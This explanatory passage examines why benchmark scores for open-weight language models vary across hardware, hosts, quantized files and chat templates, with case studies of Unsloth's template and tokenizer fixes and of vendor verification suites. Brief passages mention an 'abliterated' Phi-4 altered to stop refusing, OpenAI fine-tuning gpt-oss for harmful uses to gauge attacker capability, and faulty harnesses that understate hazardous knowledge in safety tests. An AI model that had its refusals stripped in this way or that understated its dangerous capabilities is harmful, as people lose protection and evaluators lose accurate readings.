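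To measure the effect, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models on five benchmarks under 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. They always took the most likely token, so in theory all 12 runs should have agreed. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the runs, in percentage points, for two mathematics tests.

| Model | AIME 2024, bfloat16 | AIME 2024, float32 | MATH500, bfloat16 | MATH500, float32 |
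|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The first two models write long chains of reasoning, which give an early swap more room to affect the answer. AIME 2024 also has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so the 9.15-point spread is fewer than three problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the spread is about one point. If the noise shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, it would be about 0.2 points on MMLU-Pro, too little to explain the Llama 4 gain. That estimate extrapolates from small models, since Yuan and colleagues tested none above 8 billion parameters.

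Averaging repeated runs reduces this kind of noise. When Yuan and colleagues sampled tokens at random instead and averaged 16 attempts at each AIME problem, the first model's spread across hardware settings fell to 1.7 points, and with 64 attempts to 0.4. This does not correct a bug such as the shared normalization, which pulls every run in the same direction, so averaging many runs of the broken Llama 4 would give a precise but wrong score.

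### Who hosts the model

Many testers send questions to a hosting company instead of loading the weights themselves. One open model may have twenty hosts, each with its own engine, precision and template. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, a study of such services, concludes that a model's name "is not a sufficient operational unit".

*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) tested 19 hosted versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Their scores ranged from 73.8 to 78.6 on a composite of nine quality benchmarks, and from 80.5% to 86.2% on HumanEval+, a programming test. The paper gives the gap on AIME 2025 as 9.5 points in one place and 12.5 in another, so that number deserves less trust. Six versions that used an 8-bit format or a "Turbo" setting averaged 5.5 points below the others on MATH-500.

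Whether such a loss shows up depends on the benchmark. Gao and colleagues found that mathematics and programming tests separated the 8-bit endpoints from the 16-bit ones, while quick MMLU-style tests showed no difference. Unsloth's measurements of its own quantized files fit this. In them, Gemma 3 27B scores 71.5% on MMLU in full precision, 71.47% in a 4-bit file, 68.7% in a 2-bit file and 41.87% in the smallest 1-bit file. The nearly unchanged 4-bit score doesn't prove that the file loses nothing. Unsloth cites research showing that compression can turn some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right without the total score showing either change.

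Some hosts change more than the precision. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) sent 96 requests for a single word, such as "Name a smell", to 96 endpoints of 13 open models, four times each, and compared the answers with those of known models. Ninety-two endpoints matched the model they advertised. One advertised as Llama 4 Maverick was Gemma 4. Eighteen matched the right model but still answered differently from other hosts of the same model. One cause was the reasoning setting. Of 15 endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 reasoned before almost every answer and three never did. The method identifies models and does not measure accuracy, but a mathematics score obtained with reasoning off would hardly describe the same system as one obtained with reasoning on.

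Endpoints also differ in their chat templates. AgentProv, a study Parikh cites, found that 44% of 75 endpoints departed from the official template. These departures are not necessarily harmful, and some may even be improvements, since repairs have improved other templates. *DiFR* (2025) compared five public deployments of Llama 3.1 8B with a reference version on 2,000 prompts and found that they diverged by very different amounts. It cautions that a large divergence may come from heavy quantization or from a harmless choice of template.

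### Open against closed models, and safety tests

A mistake in the setup usually lowers a score, because a wrong template, a lost answer or a distorted attention layer can easily spoil a correct answer but will rarely produce one. The developer of a closed model runs it for every tester on software built for it, while testers of an open model rely on whichever engine or host they choose. Comparisons between the two therefore tend to make open models look weaker than they are, especially in the first weeks after a release, when engine developers have had the least time to fix errors. A bug like the one in Llama 4 could account for a closed model's entire lead of two or three points over a newly released open one.

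Closed models may also get help from hidden instructions. A one-line question uses 12 input tokens on GPT-4o, but Parikh found that the same question was billed as 1,247 on Grok 4.7, which means somebody had put a long hidden text in front of it. The tester is then comparing an open model that gets only the question with a closed model that also gets instructions.

The French government has faced both problems with compar:IA, its site where people compare language models' answers in French. *compar:IA* (2026) reports that the open models at first ran without a system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation), while proprietary models typically had one, and that this may have put the open models at a disadvantage. One open model, Chocolatine, needed a custom prompt to perform comparably. The site's operators aim to use full-precision or high-quality quantized versions,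 but they acknowledge that some hosts may serve lower precision without disclosing it. Because the site ranks models by public preference, a mistake does little harm beyond some loss of prestige for the model.

In a test for dangerous capabilities, the same mistake gives false reassurance. Suppose an evaluator requires safeguards for models that score at least 50% on a test of hazardous knowledge. A model that would score 68% with a correct harness passes as harmless if a faulty harness gives it 35%, an error as large as the one Unsloth found on MMLU. Anyone who downloads the weights can later run the model properly, and the developer can't recall the weights. A low score from an outside test of an open model is therefore best read as a lower bound on its capabilities, unless the tester has first reproduced a known score with the same setup.

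Bugs affect tests of behaviour less predictably. A bug can make a model look safer, because a model that produces gibberish will not explain how to make a weapon. A missing template might make it look less safe, by removing the format in which the model learned to refuse. In a small example of the first effect from Digits, the vLLM update that raised Scout's accuracy also raised its rate of hallucination (invented answers) from 0.46% to 0.58%. Digits doesn't say how many questions it asked, and with rates this low the rise may be chance.

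## Can independent practitioners audit model releases?

Outsiders can look for faults in an open model because they have its files and, usually, the source code of the engine that runs it. They rarely have the developer's training and testing code, so they need another way to tell what correct behaviour is.

### How an outsider finds a fault

Han started on Gemma because training losses did not match. With Phi-4, by his own account, he downloaded the model from Microsoft's page, ran it and first noticed an extra end token in the output. He then turned the "add generation prompt" switch off and still got the marker that opens the assistant's turn, which led him to the line in the tokenizer settings that added it. He recognised the padding fault when he read the file because he had seen it in other models.

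Han had rearranged Phi-4's weights to fit Llama's code, which more programs support, so he had to check his own work too. He confirmed that the stored numbers matched the originals. He then fed random data through both versions and compared the values inside the layers, a kind of test that needs no benchmark questions.

Han had a reference to compare against for gpt-oss, the pair of open-weight models OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI published Harmony, a library that converts a conversation into the format the models expect, but most engines use a chat template instead. Unsloth's *gpt-oss*, a guide to running the models, describes rendering the same conversation both ways and comparing the results.

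Suppose a model calls a weather tool with the arguments `{"location": "Tokyo"}`. The template converts arguments to JSON before writing them into the prompt. This works if the calling program supplies a dictionary, but if it supplies a JSON string, the template encodes it again and produces `"{\"location\": \"Tokyo\"}"`. A person can still read the request, but the model receives different tokens from those Harmony would produce.

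The comparison also found extra newlines and wrong channel labels. Gpt-oss sorts its output into channels, with "analysis" for reasoning, "commentary" mostly for tool calls, and "final" for the answer. The template labelled the reasoning before a tool call as "final", and some other templates never used the "final" label. After the corrections, Unsloth found that its version matched Harmony's character for character, and it says some of its fixes went into OpenAI's official files.

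Other users found template errors without Unsloth's help. In a discussion on Hugging Face, a user called zhuexe compared the template with OpenAI's written guide and noticed, among other things, that it kept old reasoning it probably should have dropped. A settings file also omitted the token that ends a tool call from the list of stop tokens, so the model kept writing after the call. A separate bug report repeats another of zhuexe's points, that the token marking the format of a tool call's arguments was missing.

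A third user in the discussion, ShaohonChen, pointed out that the template and the guide ended earlier replies with different tokens. This time the template was right, and an OpenAI employee acknowledged the error in the guide and promised to correct it.

Even the reference can have bugs. Fireworks AI, which hosts models for paying customers, says it found and fixed a critical bug in Harmony's tokenizer logic. It then reran the tool-calling benchmarks and concluded that OpenAI had under-reported its own scores by 5 to 10%, though it concedes that a different test setup could explain the gap. A template that exactly matched Harmony before the fix might have copied the bug.

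Some faults only show up in a benchmark run. OpenAI's template lists "commentary" as an allowed channel even when a request contains no tools. The user who proposed *remove "commentary" from the valid channel list* tested the change on a function-calling benchmark, in a mode that describes the functions in ordinary text. Accuracy on simple Python calls rose from 1.8% to 36.6%. Accuracy fell from 99.9% to 93.8% on questions where the right response is to call nothing, because the original template's failure to produce calls had been scored as correct. An auditor who ran only those questions would have preferred the faulty template. These figures come from one user, but chance is an unlikely explanation for such a large change.

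### Getting a fix adopted

Unsloth published its Phi-4 corrections on 10 January 2025, and Microsoft later adopted the tokenizer changes. Microsoft's adoption is better evidence of a real fault than the confusing leaderboard scores. But *Request to fix bugs quicker next time*, a post on Microsoft's page, complained that the fix had taken almost a month, "an eternity in LLMs". It said many people had already downloaded the faulty version and would probably never update it.

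Derivatives of a model have to be repaired separately. In *Unsloth Tokenizer Bug Fizes*, a user asked the maker of an "abliterated" Phi-4 (altered so that it stops refusing requests) to add the corrections Microsoft had already accepted. The maker did so but had not yet verified the result. The repair depended on a volunteer noticing and asking, and it seems unlikely that anyone does this for every derivative of a popular model.

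Han said he "wouldn't blame model training teams", because large teams are hard to coordinate and such things are easy to overlook. He noticed that Microsoft's technical report showed the automatic assistant marker, and inferred that Microsoft had trained the model that way. If so, the template matched the training but still caused trouble in serving software written for the usual convention. He was less sure about the stop token and thought it could be a small mistake.

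### Errors in Unsloth's own files

Unsloth says in its guide to gpt-oss that the templates in all its versions are fixed. On 28 August 2025, gentry1337 (2025), in *Chat template differs from OpenAI's. Is it expected?*, ran a short conversation made of song lyrics through several of them. Unsloth's template for the 20B model left the "final" label off the assistant's replies, a fault Unsloth had listed in other people's templates. It also added an instruction about tool calls to a conversation with no tools. Unsloth's 120B template had neither problem.

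A bigger argument followed in February 2026. Unsloth uploaded quantized files of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 24 February and replaced them three days later. One forum user said the first version of the most popular file, Q4_K_XL, had been "broken", and that Unsloth was presenting a bug fix as a breakthrough. Han called this false. He said only the old Q4_K_XL had slightly higher perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts a sample of text), the other files were fine, and Unsloth had published 9 terabytes of research files for people to inspect.

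Unsloth's *Qwen3.5 GGUF Benchmarks* (2026) supports the critics' account of the fault. It reports that MXFP4, a 4-bit number format, is "much worse on many tensors" (the model's blocks of weights), and that Unsloth was removing it from Q4_K_XL and two other mixed-precision files. MXFP4 had saved very little space, using 4.25 bits per weight compared with 4.5 for the alternative.

Unsloth measured the damage mainly with KL divergence, which compares the full model's probabilities for the next token, p, with the compressed model's, q. The formula is Σ p ln(p/q) over all possible tokens. If the full model gives two tokens 90% and 10% and the compressed one gives them 80% and 20%, the divergence is 0.037. On 5 March Unsloth changed its method again, and the largest divergence at any position in its Q4_K_XL test fell from 5.894 to 2.877. For a token that the full model considers almost certain,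 a divergence of 5.894 means the compressed model gives it a probability of 0.3%, and a divergence of 2.877 means 5.6%. The new file is 7.8% bigger, which may account for some of the improvement.

The version just before that change compared well with rival files. Its divergence at the 99.9th percentile, which only one token in a thousand exceeds, was 0.41. A slightly larger file from the quantizer bartowski had 0.58, and a still larger one from AesSedai had 0.32. But Unsloth's page has no benchmark score for the 24 February file and no clear explanation of what was wrong with it. "Broken" may be too strong, but the complaint about the explanation seems fair.

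Unsloth also argues that perplexity and KL divergence can mislead. It cites Benjamin Marie's tests of another model, MiniMax M2.5, in which an Unsloth file beat a larger rival on two benchmarks despite worse perplexity. *Lessons from GGUF Evaluations*, from Marie's newsletter The Kaitchup, also says perplexity can mislead, but it reports that MiniMax files from several makers, including Unsloth, lost a lot of accuracy, in some cases even at 4 bits. Unsloth's files for the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 lost far less. One that reduces most weights to −1, 0 or +1 shrank the model from about 800 GB to 94 GB and raised the error rate by about 18.4%, which would turn a 20% error rate into 23.7%. Marie used only part of each benchmark, including 50 questions from GPQA, so small differences between files mean little.

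The August 2026 fault is much clearer. On the day Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B, Unsloth uploaded a version in NVFP4, a 4-bit format for NVIDIA's recent chips. *Qwen3.8-27B-NVFP4 on a single DGX Spark* (helge, 2026), a post on NVIDIA's forum, found that the tokenizer file in Unsloth's version cut every prompt to 2,048 tokens, although the model accepts 262,144. Qwen's original had no such limit. Unsloth's NVFP4 file for Qwen3.6 also had a limit, of 16,384 tokens.

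Large images made the fault visible. A 1,920 by 1,200 pixel image takes up 2,280 tokens, so the cut left too few and the program stopped with an error. The program cut long text without an error. A prompt of 7,573 tokens would have lost 73% of its content, and because the setting cuts from the end, that would have included any question placed after a long document. After reading the thread, another user wondered whether the higher limit explained the poor results that had made them give up on Unsloth's Qwen3.6 file.

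The problem may have been a side effect of quantization. To decide how to round the weights, the maker runs sample texts through the model, usually with the tokenizer set to cut them to a maximum length. Some tokenizers keep that setting, so saving the tokenizer afterwards writes the limit into the published file. Another maker of Qwen3.8 files had the same problem with a limit of 512 tokens but caught it.

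Han answered the bug report, and Unsloth replaced the tokenizer with a version byte-identical to helge's correction. The file list for Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-27B-NVFP4* shows no change to the tokenizer after mid-August, so the fix probably came within days of the release.

### Speed, access and competing copies

A single long prompt would have exposed the 2,048-token limit before publication. The Kaitchup describes a race to publish GGUF files first, because the first ones get many downloads and careful testing takes time. Marie's tests took 10 to 20 hours per file on graphics processors that cost $2.59 an hour, or $26 to $52 per processor. A company can easily afford that, so the wait is probably the bigger deterrent, because a rival may publish first.

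Access before release could ease the time pressure. In its Qwen3.8 guide, Unsloth thanks Qwen for "day zero access", and Unsloth (2025) says it worked with Google, Hugging Face and Meta on earlier repairs. Good relations help fixes reach the official files, but they also give Unsloth a reason to avoid embarrassing developers. Nothing suggests that Unsloth has hidden a fault for this reason, but when it reports none, the public can't tell whether the files had no faults or someone repaired them quietly.

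Unsloth's commercial interest matters less for claims that anyone can check, such as Han's claim about a padding token, which a skeptic can check by opening the file. It matters more for claims about how much a repair improves a model, and for how openly Unsloth describes its own mistakes. Users found the truncation fault and the gpt-oss mismatch, and an unusual result compared with other makers' files drew attention to the Qwen3.5 problem.

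Every repair outside the official files also creates another version of the model. *Enhanced Qwen 3.8 Chat Templates for vLLM* offers two templates, refers people who use other engines to a third party's set, and shows how to use its own with Unsloth's NVFP4 weights. Kritpawit published a separate copy of a Qwen3.8 NVFP4 model whose only change is the removal of the 2,048-token limit. A score for "Qwen3.8-27B" could come from any of these combinations.

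### What these checks leave out

These checks show only whether the files run as the developer intended. A model could pass them all and still owe its score to contamination, the presence of benchmark questions in its training data. Outsiders can't search for those questions without access to the data. *What does Phi-4 tell us about Open Source licenses?* notes that Microsoft has not published the code that created and processed Phi-4's training data, and has given few details about the data for its later training.

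It can also be hard to tell whether a developer reported its scores honestly. According to *In harmony with gpt-oss*, nobody outside OpenAI had reproduced the scores of gpt-oss-20b with tools, because OpenAI had disclosed neither the tools nor the harness, the program that ran them. The researchers prompted the model without describing any tools and recorded the ones it tried to call. They rebuilt those tools, wrote a harness that uses the model's native format, and reproduced the published scores. The reproduction is good evidence that OpenAI's figures were real, but it took far more work than comparing two templates.

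Safety requires yet another kind of test, because even a correct chat template doesn't show what an attacker could do with a model. OpenAI's *gpt oss*, the safety report for the gpt-oss models, describes an experiment in which OpenAI estimated this by fine-tuning the larger model for harmful uses.

Outsiders can test a closed model through its public service, but they need the company's permission to examine its weights, template or serving code. The company can also set the terms of that access.

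### More formal checks

In August 2025 the independent tester Artificial Analysis ran AIME 2025 on gpt-oss-120B as served by different hosting companies. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reported median scores from 36.7% to 93.3%. The lowest came from a company that sells heavily compressed models. Microsoft's Azure scored 80% because an old version of vLLM ignored the high reasoning effort setting and ran every request at medium. Within days Azure and another host, Groq, had reached 93.3%, while Amazon fell from 83.3% to 80%.

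Willison called for a conformance suite, a standard set of cases that any host could run, but noted that a model's answers can vary between runs. Templates are easier to test because the same conversation should always produce the same string. A developer could publish a few hundred conversations with the exact tokens each should produce, and anyone could then find a template error in seconds.

OpenAI provides some of the tools for an independent audit. Its *gpt-oss* guides page includes a guide to verifying implementations, and the company publishes a compatibility test for hosts and an evaluation suite. Willison ran part of the suite on a laptop in *Running a gpt-oss eval suite against LM Studio on a Mac*. The run gave the 20B model 30 problems, eight times each, and took about three and a half hours.

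Moonshot, the Chinese lab that makes the Kimi models, has a more thorough scheme. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* introduces a vendor verifier with six checks. It explains that many of the odd scores users had reported came from wrong sampling settings. The first check therefore covers those settings. EvalScope, an evaluation tool that has adopted this check, sends a host forbidden values, such as a wrong temperature, and verifies that the host rejects them.

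The other checks target particular failures. A five-minute test of reading text in images catches gross errors in image handling. AIME 2025 produces long answers, which reveal memory bugs and quantization damage that don't show up in short ones. Moonshot publishes its own score of 98.4 for comparison. A tool-calling check measures how often a host's model calls a tool in the same cases as Moonshot's own service. If Moonshot's model calls a tool in 100 cases and the host's model in 90, with 81 cases in common, then 90% of the host's calls match Moonshot's, and the host has made 81% of the calls Moonshot made. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × 0.90 × 0.81 ÷ (0.90 + 0.81), or 0.85.

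The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each, or 240 processor-hours, which is a lot for a volunteer. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to test before a release, and it plans a public leaderboard of their results. But it keeps the coding-agent test private because that test depends on its own sandbox. Because Moonshot supplies both the model and the reference scores, the verifier can show that a host matches Moonshot, but not that Moonshot's scores are free of contamination.

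Makers of quantized files can publish checks too. For its NVFP4 version of Qwen3.8-27B, Red Hat AI compares benchmark scores with the full-precision model, averages three to eight runs per test and publishes the commands needed to repeat them. Unsloth's guide to the same model reports that its own NVFP4 version and the original have the same most likely token 92 to 97% of the time. That figure is useful, but Red Hat's score comparison is more relevant to benchmark readers.

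Audits help little if the files change without a record. Hugging Face gives every revision of a model an identifier, so a tester can "pin" a score to the exact files used, and a changelog can explain what each revision altered. In launch week, a user opened a thread titled "Changelog?" on the Hugging Face page for Unsloth's files, *Qwen3.8-27B-NVFP4*. Unsloth then "super-squashed" the history, merging all earlier revisions into one, and the faulty tokenizer is no longer visible there. Someone who tested the model on its first day can't use that page to check whether the 2,048-token limit affected the score.
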